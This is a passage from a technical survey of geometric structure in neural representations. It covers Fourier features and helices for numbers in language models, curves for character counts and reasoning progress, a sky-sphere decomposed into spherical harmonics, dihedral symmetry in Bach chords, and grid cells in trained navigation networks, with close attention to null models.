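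Much of this evidence also fits the helix. A neuron that depends on the period-10 circle of the sum is active whenever the sum has a certain last digit, which the classification would count as a heuristic. A neuron that is most active for a range of answers could depend on the slowly varying part of the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of helix functions, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

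The two accounts differ in how the neurons relate to one another. If a model adds on circles, the neurons that share a period should together produce the sum's position on the circle for that period. There is no reason to expect this from a collection of unrelated heuristics. Feucht and colleagues found such groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

Models may also differ in how much they rely on the Fourier features. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used optimisation to find a small set of directions along which swapping two problems' activations also swaps the answers, then ranked them by alignment with the Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the eleven most closely aligned directions recovered 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, the top eleven recovered only 23% and the other eleven about 7%, so the full effect required both sets.

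The 84% is less impressive given that, even in Llama, those eleven directions overlapped only 13% with the Fourier features. A more direct test set the Fourier features to their values for a different number. The intended number became the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma, which is no better than chance. Gemma 4 splits numbers into single digits, so a helix that covers all the numbers up to 99 may be less useful in it.

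### Fourier peaks without readable remainders

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are much more common than evidence for a helix. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures, and in older word vectors such as GloVe. They also found the same peaks without any model, in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. These peaks presumably arise because people favour round numbers.

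Fu and colleagues asked whether a peak at period T means that a linear probe can read the remainder of n after division by T. For T = 10, this remainder is the last digit. Their theorem concerns the vectors e(n) for N numbers, where N is a multiple of T. Let Φ_T be the total Fourier power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. If we group the numbers by remainder and average the vectors in each group, then Φ_T/N is the mean squared distance of the group averages from the overall average.

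According to the first part of the theorem, power at these frequencies is necessary. If Φ_T is zero, all the group averages are equal, and a logistic regression probe, the kind Fu and colleagues mainly used, learns nothing. The theorem extends this to every linear probe, which is too strong. Suppose the even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

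The second part says that power is not sufficient, because the distance between averages says nothing about the spread within each group. To prove it, Fu and colleagues write n = r + Tm, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T, and give each number the single value e(n) = Ar + Bm. Here is a small example with T = 2 and A = 3:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
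| e(n) with B = 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| e(n) with B = 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |

In both rows, the odd numbers average 3 higher than the even numbers, so Φ_2 is 18. With B = 0.5, a cut at 2 separates even from odd perfectly. With B = 4, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no single cut classifies more than five of the eight correctly. For T = 10 and N = 1,000, the same interleaving limits any linear probe to 10.9% accuracy, barely above the 10% from guessing.

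A visible peak requires more than some power at that frequency, because it has to stand out from neighbouring frequencies. The row with B = 4 has a visible peak at period 2, where the power is nearly twice that at the next frequency. But even the plain number line e(n) = n (A = 1, B = 2) has some power at period 2.

### What networks learn beyond frequency

Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same ten billion tokens of web text. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. At period 10, the transformer's probe scored 85, which means it identified a number's last digit correctly about 87% of the time. The probe for Gated DeltaNet, another architecture, scored 78. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe scored no better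 than chance. Variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured the differences between digits. Adding connections that carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged raised the LSTM's score to 39.

The score measures how the groups are arranged, so a low score doesn't mean the information is missing. The transformer scored only 64 for remainders modulo 5, although a number's last digit determines the remainder. Reading the last digit and then working out the remainder from it would score about 84.

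Fu and colleagues also changed the training data or limited which tokens the transformer could combine. The peaks remained in every case, but the probe scores sometimes fell.

| Change in training | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72 |
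| Context limited to 2 tokens | 41 |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random by frequency | Chance |

The last row is a null model applied to the training data. It keeps the frequency of every number but destroys its relation to the surrounding words and to other numbers. The peaks remain, so they are not evidence that a network has learned anything about numbers beyond how common each one is. The swapped sequences keep realistic runs of numbers but separate them from their text. The large drop in that row means the words around a number are an important source of information about its last digit.

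Full-size pretrained models do much better. In eight of them, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. Llama-3-8B also scored 99.8 for remainders modulo 3, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 modulo 7. The generalised helix includes neither period 3 nor period 7, so its four periods do not fully describe how these models represent numbers, whatever their role in addition.

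The periods depend on the number base and on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Transformers trained only on six-digit addition in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 learned them modulo 3, 5 and 15. Those trained in base 16 learned none of the tested remainders. When a tokenizer splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, the network has to add each block modulo 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000. When every number was a single token, the periods varied with the random seed and the training method, and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

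### A curve for counting characters

Language models also represent position in a text along curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text wrapped to a fixed width, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line contains. They averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a curve that resembles a helix.

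A random walk would also put about 91% of its variance into six components, so the evidence for the curve comes from interventions. Gurnee and colleagues removed these six dimensions and compared the damage with that from removing six random ones. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a line with 42 characters and replaced its activations with the averages for other character counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

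The model shifts the curve along itself. Some attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, using a linear map that matches each count to a slightly larger width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how much room is left. These shifts resemble a group action, but the counts have two ends and don't wrap around, so shifting 145 by ten gives a count outside the range. The steps are also unequal, because the model distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones.

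Gurnee and colleagues attribute the twists to the small number of dimensions available. Suppose each count's representation should be similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but with only a few, the best approximation makes similarity rise and fall as the counts get further apart. If the counts formed a closed circle, their coordinates would be Fourier waves, as they are for the months. On Haiku's curve, Fourier waves explain up to 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

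### Helices for turns and reasoning progress

A conversation between a user and an assistant repeats, since the user speaks again after each reply. One exploratory experiment looked for a matching helix in a small Llama model, using 50 generated conversations of five rounds each. A probe for the position within the round worked about as well as a probe for its sine and cosine. Some pairs of principal components traced a rough ellipse once per round. With the activations in shuffled order, the probes did no better than predicting the average, and even the best pair of components had no visible pattern.

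This control included the search for the best pair, but it removed all smoothness, so activations that drift steadily during each round and then jump back would also beat it. A test for wrap-around would compare the end of the assistant's turn with the start of the user's next turn. The experiment also had no intervention, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the pattern.

In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues apply PCA and Fourier analysis to Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models and report a helix that makes exactly one turn while a model works through a chain of reasoning. The second principal component of a random walk also completes one full cycle, so the Fourier spectrum is not evidence of a helix without a comparison to such walks.

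Their three interventions are more informative, but one counts against the helix as a full description. When they replaced the activations with an artificial helix that turned at constant speed, the reasoning collapsed, which they attribute to numerical information in the same subspace. Removing the attention heads most responsible for the slow wave made the outputs much longer. Changing the speed of the helix also changed the output length, and accuracy was highest at 0.85 times the normal speed. These results indicate that the subspace affects when the model stops, but a straight line from start to finish could also explain them.

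Random walks with the same step sizes as the real path are a suitable null for this kind of path. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of text compression, used them to test the paths of its compressed representations. In smaller models, the real paths needed 82–89% as many dimensions as the random walks, so most of their apparent simplicity was what chance would produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real paths needed 1.6 times as many dimensions as the random walks. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) also found that longer outputs automatically change a path's measured geometry, and that comparisons between easy and hard problems are misleading unless they adjust for length.

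Models can also encode progress without a helix. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes assigned activations to the correct tenth of the reasoning about 29% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A stricter baseline would predict progress from the number of tokens so far, because a token near the start of the text is probably near the start of the reasoning, whatever the activations contain.

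## A sphere of stars and a circle of chords

Months and weekdays have an obvious symmetry group, the cyclic shifts. For other sets of items, several symmetries or layouts could explain the same data. A model could place the stars on a sphere, on a flat chart or at their true distances in space, and two different groups act on the chords of a Bach chorale. Comparing a candidate's fit against shuffled labels can't settle which one is right, because several candidates would pass that test.

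### Decoding positions in the sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked in seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters for the sky positions of 188 objects. The objects were 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is" and "stargazers spot X right beside", none of which mentions coordinates.

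A position in the sky is a direction, so it corresponds to a point (x, y, z) on a sphere of radius 1. Berdnikov and Liokumovich reduced the activations at the end of each prompt to eight principal components and used linear regression to predict the three coordinates from them. They tested each object by fitting the regression to the other 187 and predicting the one left out. In six of the models, the predictions at the best layers explained 65–85% of the variance in the coordinates, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Most constellations have a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so a typical prediction lands in or near the right one. However, the fit usually included objects closely related to the one left out, such as the star Rigel when Orion was omitted, so leaving out a whole region of the sky at a time would be a harder test.

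The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did much worse, and putting the prompts into its usual chat format lowered its score further. Yet when asked directly for coordinates, it gave positions within one degree of the true ones for over 70% of the objects. A model can therefore locate stars accurately without this sphere, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the other models use it for.

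The result also depends on the wording of the prompts. The researchers began with a more varied set and kept the prompts that worked best, which ask about close neighbours and make clear that the subject is the night sky. With generic prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the first eight components held almost no information about position. A weak signal appeared in the first 32 components and faded in later layers. The evidence therefore concerns how models represent a star when the prompt asks what lies near it.

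### Flat chart, globe or real distances

An earlier blog post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, decoded (x, y, z) coordinates for landmarks on Earth from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an average error of 535 miles on held-out landmarks. But it did not test whether a globe describes the activations better than the flat map of latitude and longitude that *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found in Llama 2.

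For the sky, the flat alternative to a sphere is a chart of declination (the counterpart of latitude) and right ascension (the counterpart of longitude). A successful probe for the sphere can't rule out the chart, because the two have similar coordinates. For example, declination is almost the same as its sine, which is one of the three coordinates on the sphere. The main difference is that the chart has to cut the sky where right ascension jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so two stars just either side of the cut are neighbours in the sky but lie at opposite edges of the chart.

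Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore compared distances. If a representation consists of several independent coordinates, the squared distance between two points is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. They fitted the squared distances between activations as a weighted sum of such squared differences, with three terms for the sphere and two for the chart. Right ascension got a weight of zero or less. The sphere's coordinates kept substantial weights, even leaving out the one that resembles declination. This is good evidence against a flat chart in those eight components.

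They also checked for a true three-dimensional map. The distances to the stars span about three orders of magnitude, so a literal map was unlikely, but a model could still place remote stars further from the centre. The correlations between a star's actual distance and its distance from the centre were weak and inconsistent across models, and only Llama-3.3's reached significance, barely. Constellations were further from the centre than stars, and this effect was much clearer.

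### From symmetric statistics to irreps

Storan and colleagues proposed an explanation for the sphere by extending the derivation of the month circle to other groups. In that derivation, a word's coordinates come from the leading eigenvectors of M, a matrix whose entries measure how much more often than chance each pair of words appears together.

Their first theorem concerns a finite group G that acts on the words so that, for any two words, exactly one element of G takes the first to the second. Each word then corresponds to an element of G, as each month corresponds to a calendar shift. Suppose also that the entry of M for two words stays the same when the same element of G moves both. The entry for words g and h then depends only on g⁻¹h, so we can write it as C(g⁻¹h), where the function C is called the kernel.

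For an irrep ρ, let Ĉ(ρ) = Σ_k C(k)ρ(k), and let u be an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ. Substituting h = gk gives

Σ_h C(g⁻¹h) ρ(h)u = Σ_k C(k) ρ(g)ρ(k)u = ρ(g)Ĉ(ρ)u = λρ(g)u.

The left side is M applied to the vectors ρ(h)u, so each entry of ρ(g)u, as a function of g, is an eigenvector of M. By the theorem, these functions, taken over all irreps, form a complete set. Every coordinate of the word vectors is therefore an entry of an irrep's matrices, up to scaling and a choice of axes. An irrep of dimension d contributes eigenvalues that each occur at least d times. The text determines the eigenvalues, and so which irreps come first. For irreps of more than one dimension, it also determines the vectors u, which affect how the words are arranged.

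### Why dependence on angle gives spherical harmonics

The stars can't be matched one to one with rotations, so the second theorem instead assumes that the entry of M for two objects depends only on the angle between them, and treats the sky as a continuous surface.

Applying M to a function on the sphere then works like a blur. It replaces the value at each point with a weighted sum of the values at all points, where each weight depends only on the angle between the two points. So rotating the function and then blurring it gives the same result as blurring it and then rotating it.

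This restricts the blur severely. The functions on a sphere split into irreps of the rotation group with dimensions 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, each of which occurs exactly once. An operation that commutes with every rotation can't mix different irreps, and within each one it can only multiply every function by the same number. The functions in the irrep of dimension 2ℓ + 1 are the spherical harmonics of degree ℓ, the sphere's counterpart of sine and cosine waves. Their eigenvalue is

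c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt,

where t is the cosine of the angle and runs from −1 to 1, and P_ℓ is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ. The first two are P₁ = t and P₂ = (3t² − 1)/2.

The harmonics of degree 1 are x, y and z, so those three dimensions put every star at its true position on a sphere. The five of degree 2 are combinations such as xy and x² − y², which have the same value at opposite points of the sky. If C(t) = t, only degree 1 contributes and the result is a plain sphere. A kernel that is high for close neighbours and nearly flat elsewhere also needs higher degrees, which bend the sphere through further dimensions, as the second wave bends the month circle into a saddle.

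### Harmonics in the activations

The theory therefore predicts what comes after the first three dimensions. Storan and colleagues tested this on the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released, using the Gram matrix in place of M. They gave less weight to objects in crowded parts of the sky, because the theorem assumes even coverage. (Karkada and colleagues had the same difficulty with US states, where uneven spacing meant that the predicted waves matched only qualitatively.)

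In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mainly of degree 1 and the next four mainly of degree 2, followed by degree 3. The predicted block sizes are three for degree 1 and five for degree 2. The first block has an extra component because one mostly separates stars from constellations. Five of the seven models had harmonics in roughly this order, Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b was again the outlier.

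To compare individual objects, Storan and colleagues searched the first four components of Mistral Large 2 for the three-dimensional subspace that best matched the degree-1 harmonics. After alignment, the average cosine similarity between an object's position there and its true position was 0.92. When they reassigned the positions at random and repeated the search, the average was 0.12. For degree 2, they searched components 5 to 12 and got 0.73, compared with 0.17 for randomly reassigned positions. They chose both ranges after seeing where each degree was strong and did not repeat that choice for the random positions, but the gaps are far too large for this to explain.

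Like other label shuffles, this null can't distinguish symmetry from smoothness. The leading components of any smooth map of the sky would probably capture its slowest variations, which are the low-degree harmonics. A more specific measure is how much of the Gram matrix the angle alone explains. For Mistral Large 2 this R² was 0.49, against 0.002 for shuffled objects, so the symmetry is real but accounts for only about half of the variation. Across the five models with clear harmonics, R² ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. A sharper test would check whether the components within each block have equal variances. If similarity fell faster from north to south than from east to west, the components could still come in roughly the right order, but their variances would differ.

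The degree-1 spherical harmonics in the representation form the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. Adding the higher degrees changes the sphere's shape but not its topology, so Storan and colleagues draw too strong a contrast when they conclude that the representation is made of spherical harmonics and is not a sphere.

The result also doesn't mean that the models rotate anything. In the theorem, rotations leave the statistics unchanged, and a model only has to place each object according to those statistics. Almost every rotation moves the stars to places where there are no stars, so it doesn't permute the items as a calendar shift does. Neither study intervened on the activations. One could replace Orion's position in the degree-1 dimensions with that of Scorpius and see whether the model then names a constellation near Scorpius as the closest to Orion. Testing for rotations would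 require a task that involves them, such as asking which constellation is 90 degrees west of a given star.

### Books chosen for their agreement with the sky

When the theorem is applied to the Gram matrix, it also doesn't explain how the model came to have the symmetry. If the inner products of the activations depend only on angle, the activations' components are harmonics, whatever produced that symmetry. To connect the sphere to text, Storan and colleagues had to find the same symmetry in how often writers mention sky objects together.

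In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the correlation between the entries of M and the cosine of the true angle was only 0.01, partly because star names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually mean something else. Storan and colleagues then examined 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which this correlation was significant. These are mostly guides that lead the reader across the sky from one object to the next. Together they contain 131,000 words and punctuation marks, and mention 39 of the objects often enough to analyse.

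Word vectors from the four books matched the degree-1 harmonics with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. But the books were selected by a correlation with the cosine of the angle, which almost directly measures the degree-1 component, so the selection favours this result. The shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this, because positions were shuffled only after the books had been chosen. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the result, since only about one of 24 books should pass at the 5% level, and the four had p-values of about 0.01 or less. The degree-2 match depends less on the selection, but it was weaker, at 0.39 compared with 0.27 for shuffled positions. Choosing the books with half of the objects and testing them on the other half would remove most of the selection bias.

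In simulated books with exact symmetry and the same total length as the real ones, the degree-1 match was usually between 0.27 and 0.56. The real books matched better than 93% of the simulations, as one might expect after selecting favourable books. About 32 to 64 times as much text would raise the simulated match to that of Mistral Large 2. A model's training data could plausibly include that much, but the simulation assumes that the symmetry is exact.

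### Two groups that act on the same chords

Music provides a cleaner comparison between symmetries. An octave has twelve notes, which we can number from 0 (C) to 11 (B) around a clock. A major triad is a chord made of a root, the note four steps above it and the note seven steps above it. In a minor triad, the middle note is three steps above the root. There are twelve of each, which gives 24 chords.

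Transposition adds a fixed number to every note. Inversion subtracts every note from a fixed number, which reflects the clock and turns major triads into minor ones. For example, subtracting the notes of C major (0, 4, 7) from 0 gives 0, 8 and 5, which is F minor. The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions form the dihedral group of order 24, the symmetries of a regular twelve-sided polygon. For any two triads, exactly one of these operations takes the first to the second, so the first theorem applies.

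*Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2009) describes a second group on the same 24 chords. Its generators are three operations, P, L and R, which each change one note of a chord and keep the other two. P takes C major to C minor, L takes it to E minor, and R takes it to A minor. This PLR group is also dihedral of order 24, and for any two triads, again exactly one element takes one to the other. The two groups are isomorphic, but they move the chords differently.

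Symmetry under the two groups therefore also implies different chord statistics. Applying R and then L takes C major to F major but A minor to E minor. If chord statistics were symmetric under the PLR group, C major and A minor, which share two notes, would appear together as often as F major and E minor, which share none. Transposition and inversion take C major and A minor only to pairs related in the same way.

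### Choosing a symmetry for Bach

Storan and colleagues extracted about 24,000 chords from 371 Bach chorales and computed M for the 24 triads. They then compared eight hypotheses about the symmetry of M, including those in the table. For each hypothesis, they averaged the entries of M that should be equal under that hypothesis and calculated the group-averaging R², here with the diagonal included.

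| Assumed symmetry | Free parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| PLR group | 19 | 0.442 |
| Major and minor chords transposed separately | 15 | 0.440 |
| One cycle through all 24 chords | 13 | 0.699 |
| Each major chord merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |

The PLR group is the best-matched alternative, with the same abstract structure and number of parameters as the group of transpositions and inversions, but it does far worse. Adding inversion to transposition can never raise R², because it only adds constraints. Transposition alone has seven parameters for pairs of major chords, seven for pairs of minor chords and twelve for mixed pairs. Inversion requires the first two sets to be equal, which removes seven parameters and lowers R² by only 0.008.

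The evidence for the full dihedral group is therefore the match between those two sets of seven numbers. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to an R² of 0.822, but transposition symmetry alone would also do better than random relabelling. A specific test of inversion could keep the transposition symmetry and randomly reassign the seven minor values to the seven intervals.

To compare the hypotheses on new data, Storan and colleagues split the chorales in half, averaged M under each hypothesis in one half, and used the result to predict the chord vectors in the other. Using the full first half, the unaveraged matrix predicted slightly better than any symmetry, so M contains real departures from all of them. Transposition, with and without inversion, was close behind. With only 12 chorales, the dihedral group predicted best, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. The unaveraged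 matrix needed about 50 chorales to match it, so the symmetry is a good approximation that reduces the amount of data needed.

In the leading plane of the chord vectors, the main irrep rotates chords by 150 degrees per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours and the plane contains the circle of fifths from music theory. Under transposition alone, the major and minor chords could lie on circles of different sizes, but inversion requires both circles to have the same radius. The predicted positions matched the real ones with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. This match adds little evidence beyond the R², because the prediction comes from averaging the same matrix that produced the vectors.

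The result for ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is stronger because the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about its activations. In its third layer, the average activations for the 24 triads formed the same pair of circles, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. Storan and colleagues chose this layer because the irrep was prominent there, so a fair null would require repeating the layer search for each shuffle.

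## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

A network that navigates has to carry out the operations of a group, whereas a model can place stars on a sphere without rotating them. The network's task is path integration, which means tracking its position by adding up its own movements. On a flat floor, these movements form the translation group. They combine like arrows laid end to end, and their order doesn't change the result.

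Rats probably do this with grid cells, neurons discovered in the entorhinal cortex in 2005. As a rat explores a floor, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice. Since 2018, several teams have reported similar units in artificial networks trained on path integration. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether the lattices result from the task or from the teams' other choices.

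### From translations to a torus

Let g(x) be the list of firing rates at position x. *Actionable Neural Representations* (Dorrell, Latham and colleagues, 2022) requires each movement d to have a matrix T(d) such that g(x + d) = T(d)g(x) for every starting position x. These matrices form a group representation, and as with calendar shifts, the irreps are waves. If firing rates are bounded, each neuron's map of the floor must therefore be a sum of plane waves, and N neurons can use at most N/2 frequencies between them.

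Most such sums never repeat exactly, but the firing patterns of grid cells do. Grid cells come in modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. Moving from one lattice point to the next therefore returns the whole module to the same state. The module's states correspond to the points of a single tile of the lattice, a parallelogram whose opposite sides are joined to form a torus. A square lattice also gives a torus, so the torus doesn't explain why the lattice is hexagonal. One module's activity isn't enough to distinguish places a lattice step apart, but a rat has a handful of modules with different spacings, which together can distinguish them.

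The algebraic claim is that the maps of the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another. A lattice in one unit's map is not enough to support this claim.

### How lattices appeared in trained networks

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks to work out their position in a two-dimensional arena from their velocity. Some units developed grid-like maps, while others fired along borders or in bands. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out in their review, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, that the grids were often square. Banino and colleagues (2018) reported units with hexagonal grids in a larger network trained with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

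Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found that the shape of the lattice in a similar network depended on the training settings. They varied the learning rate, which scales each update of the weights, and gradient clipping, which caps the gradients behind the updates. Only a low learning rate with strict clipping gave hexagonal lattices. Four-sided lattices began to appear at a high learning rate and became pervasive without clipping. They also found grid-like maps in a network that located itself from images alone, without path integration.

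Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, offered an explanation of when each lattice appears. Their networks don't output coordinates. They output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around one spot on the floor. The argument has four steps:

1. If identical place cells cover the floor evenly, the similarity of their activity at two positions depends only on the displacement between them. The eigenvectors of the similarity matrix are then plane waves, for the same reason that the months gave waves.
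2. A network that has to reproduce the place cells from a few units does best with the waves that have the most power in the place cells' response.
3. If the response is a Gaussian bump, power is highest at frequency zero, which has no pattern. If it is a bump with an inhibitory surround, power can peak on a ring of frequencies, with every direction equally strong.
4. Requiring non-negative activations favours sets of three waves whose frequency vectors add up to zero. Three vectors of equal length do this only at 120 degrees to one another, and three such waves make a hexagonal lattice.

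None of these steps involves velocity. A feedforward network that does no path integration developed hexagonal maps under the same two conditions, an inhibitory surround and non-negativity (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*).

### How to score a grid

Most of these studies rely on a grid score. To compute it, researchers average a unit's activity in each small patch of floor and correlate the resulting map with shifted copies of itself. For a grid cell, this gives a central peak with six others around it. They cut out the ring that contains the six outer peaks, rotate it, and correlate it with the unrotated ring. A hexagonal lattice matches itself at 60 and 120 degrees but not at 30, 90 or 150. One common score is the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150.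 Another uses the average of each group instead. A similar score based on 90-degree rotation detects square lattices.

A single triangle of blobs can score well, so a high score doesn't guarantee a lattice. The score also ignores orientation. Two lattices rotated 30 degrees relative to each other can both score highly, although no shift maps one onto the other. A network whose units all score highly may therefore still lack the structure that the translation group requires.

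Smooth random maps sometimes look hexagonal too. The right null is random noise smoothed as much as the real maps, with negative values cut off if the network cuts them off. When Sorscher and colleagues compared the units in Banino and colleagues' network with smoothed noise, the units' grid scores were no higher. The null also has to include as many maps as the network has units. If one noise map in 1,000 exceeds the grid-score threshold, a network of 1,024 units with no real grid cells would have a 64% chance of containing at least one apparent grid cell.

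### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) examined how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser, random seed and target encoding (the form in which the network reports its position). A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

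Most of the networks learned to navigate, but fewer than 10% of those that did had a possible grid cell. This percentage depends on how many networks the researchers trained with each setting, so it isn't a general rate. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, and they counted a network if just one of its units might be a grid cell. Both choices favoured finding grids.

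The breakdown by target encoding is more informative:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | No grid cells |
| Gaussian place cells | No lattices beyond what smoothed noise gives |
| Difference of two Gaussians | Lattices at most rarely |
| Difference of two softmaxes | Grid cells, at suitable widths |

The last two targets look almost the same, since both subtract a wide bump from a narrow one. The softmax gives both bumps the same total over all place cells, so they cancel at frequency zero and the ring of frequencies dominates. The earlier papers described two Gaussians of equal height, although their code used softmaxes. At equal height, the wide bump has the larger total. If it is twice as wide as the narrow one, the formula for a Gaussian's spectrum gives about a hundred times more power at frequency zero than on the ring. Schaeffer and colleagues found no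 grids with the equal-height version.

They also adjusted the heights to put the peak on a ring, as the theory requires. Of 1,086 such runs, one scored better than the softmax networks, and two runs that differed from it only in the random seed did poorly. Even with softmaxes, the results depended on the place cells' width. They report that 12 cm worked well, while 11 and 13 cm produced grids much less often. The width also set the lattice spacing. Nearly every network had only one module.

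Real place cells have firing fields of different widths and often respond at several locations. When the team gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks still navigated accurately, but the grid patterns disappeared.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. They took the critique to be an accusation of hidden fine-tuning, and argued that their theory already explained which networks should form grids. They also disputed two of the critique's results, releasing code in which Gaussian targets gave square lattices and reporting that softmax networks formed grids at all widths from 11 to 13 cm.

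Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered both points. The new code used a more complicated network with 50% dropout, and the lattices vanished when they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimiser. Navigation remained accurate without the dropout. On width, they noted that their own sweep had covered 8 to 20 cm. They repeated it with 4,096 units, as in the reply, instead of their original 1,024, and again found that grids depended strongly on the width. They also found that requiring non-negative activations raised the scores for square lattices even more than for hexagonal ones, whereas the theory predicts it should favour hexagons.

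Both sides accept that path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues describe non-negative firing and centre-surround targets as essential, but call these constraints simple and biologically plausible. Their critics say that the target already builds in the grid pattern. The evidence favours the critics on this point, because researchers have not observed place cells with such surrounds. Dorrell and Whittington consider this lack of evidence a greater threat to the theory than its need for fine-tuning, since a brain could use the parameters that work.

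### Reporting the whole search

If researchers adjust the target, width and learning rate until hexagons appear, the grid score has in effect become part of the training objective. A high score is then not a successful prediction, even if every unit scores higher than smoothed noise, because that comparison accounts for the choice of units within one network but not for the choice among networks.

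A report of such a structure should therefore include every setting tried, the number of seeds for each, and how many networks learned the task with the structure and how many without it. The researchers should then fix the settings and train networks from new seeds. If most of these networks form grids, the result is real, but it shows only that this architecture forms grids when given these targets. To claim that the task itself causes the grids, the researchers would also have to show that grids still form after changes that don't affect performance on the task. The grids in the 2022 study failed this test because they disappeared when the place cells were made more realistic.

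Resemblance to recorded neurons can't replace this evidence. Sorscher and colleagues predicted the maps of 778 rat neurons nearly as well from their network's maps as from another rat's neurons. But random maps with the same mean and covariance as the rat neurons did about equally well.

### A torus in recorded neurons

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues looked for the torus directly in brain recordings in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022). They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats, identified six modules with 66 to 189 grid cells each, and applied persistent homology to the joint activity of each module's cells. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, so if the activity lies on a torus, exactly these features should persist over a wide range of distances.

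The null data came from shifting each cell's spikes in time by a separate random amount, which preserves each cell's firing pattern but destroys its coordination with the others. The features of the torus lasted much longer in the real data than in the shuffled data. This comparison alone would be weak evidence for a torus, since any coordinated activity might produce longer-lasting features than the shuffled data, but smoothness doesn't readily produce two loops and a cavity together.

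A torus is almost expected when a rat explores an open floor, because the researchers had grouped the cells by their shared lattice. The cells kept their positions on the torus when the rats slept, which is stronger evidence. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) also reports the torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. Movement along a line can't produce a two-dimensional torus, so the structure must come from the brain.

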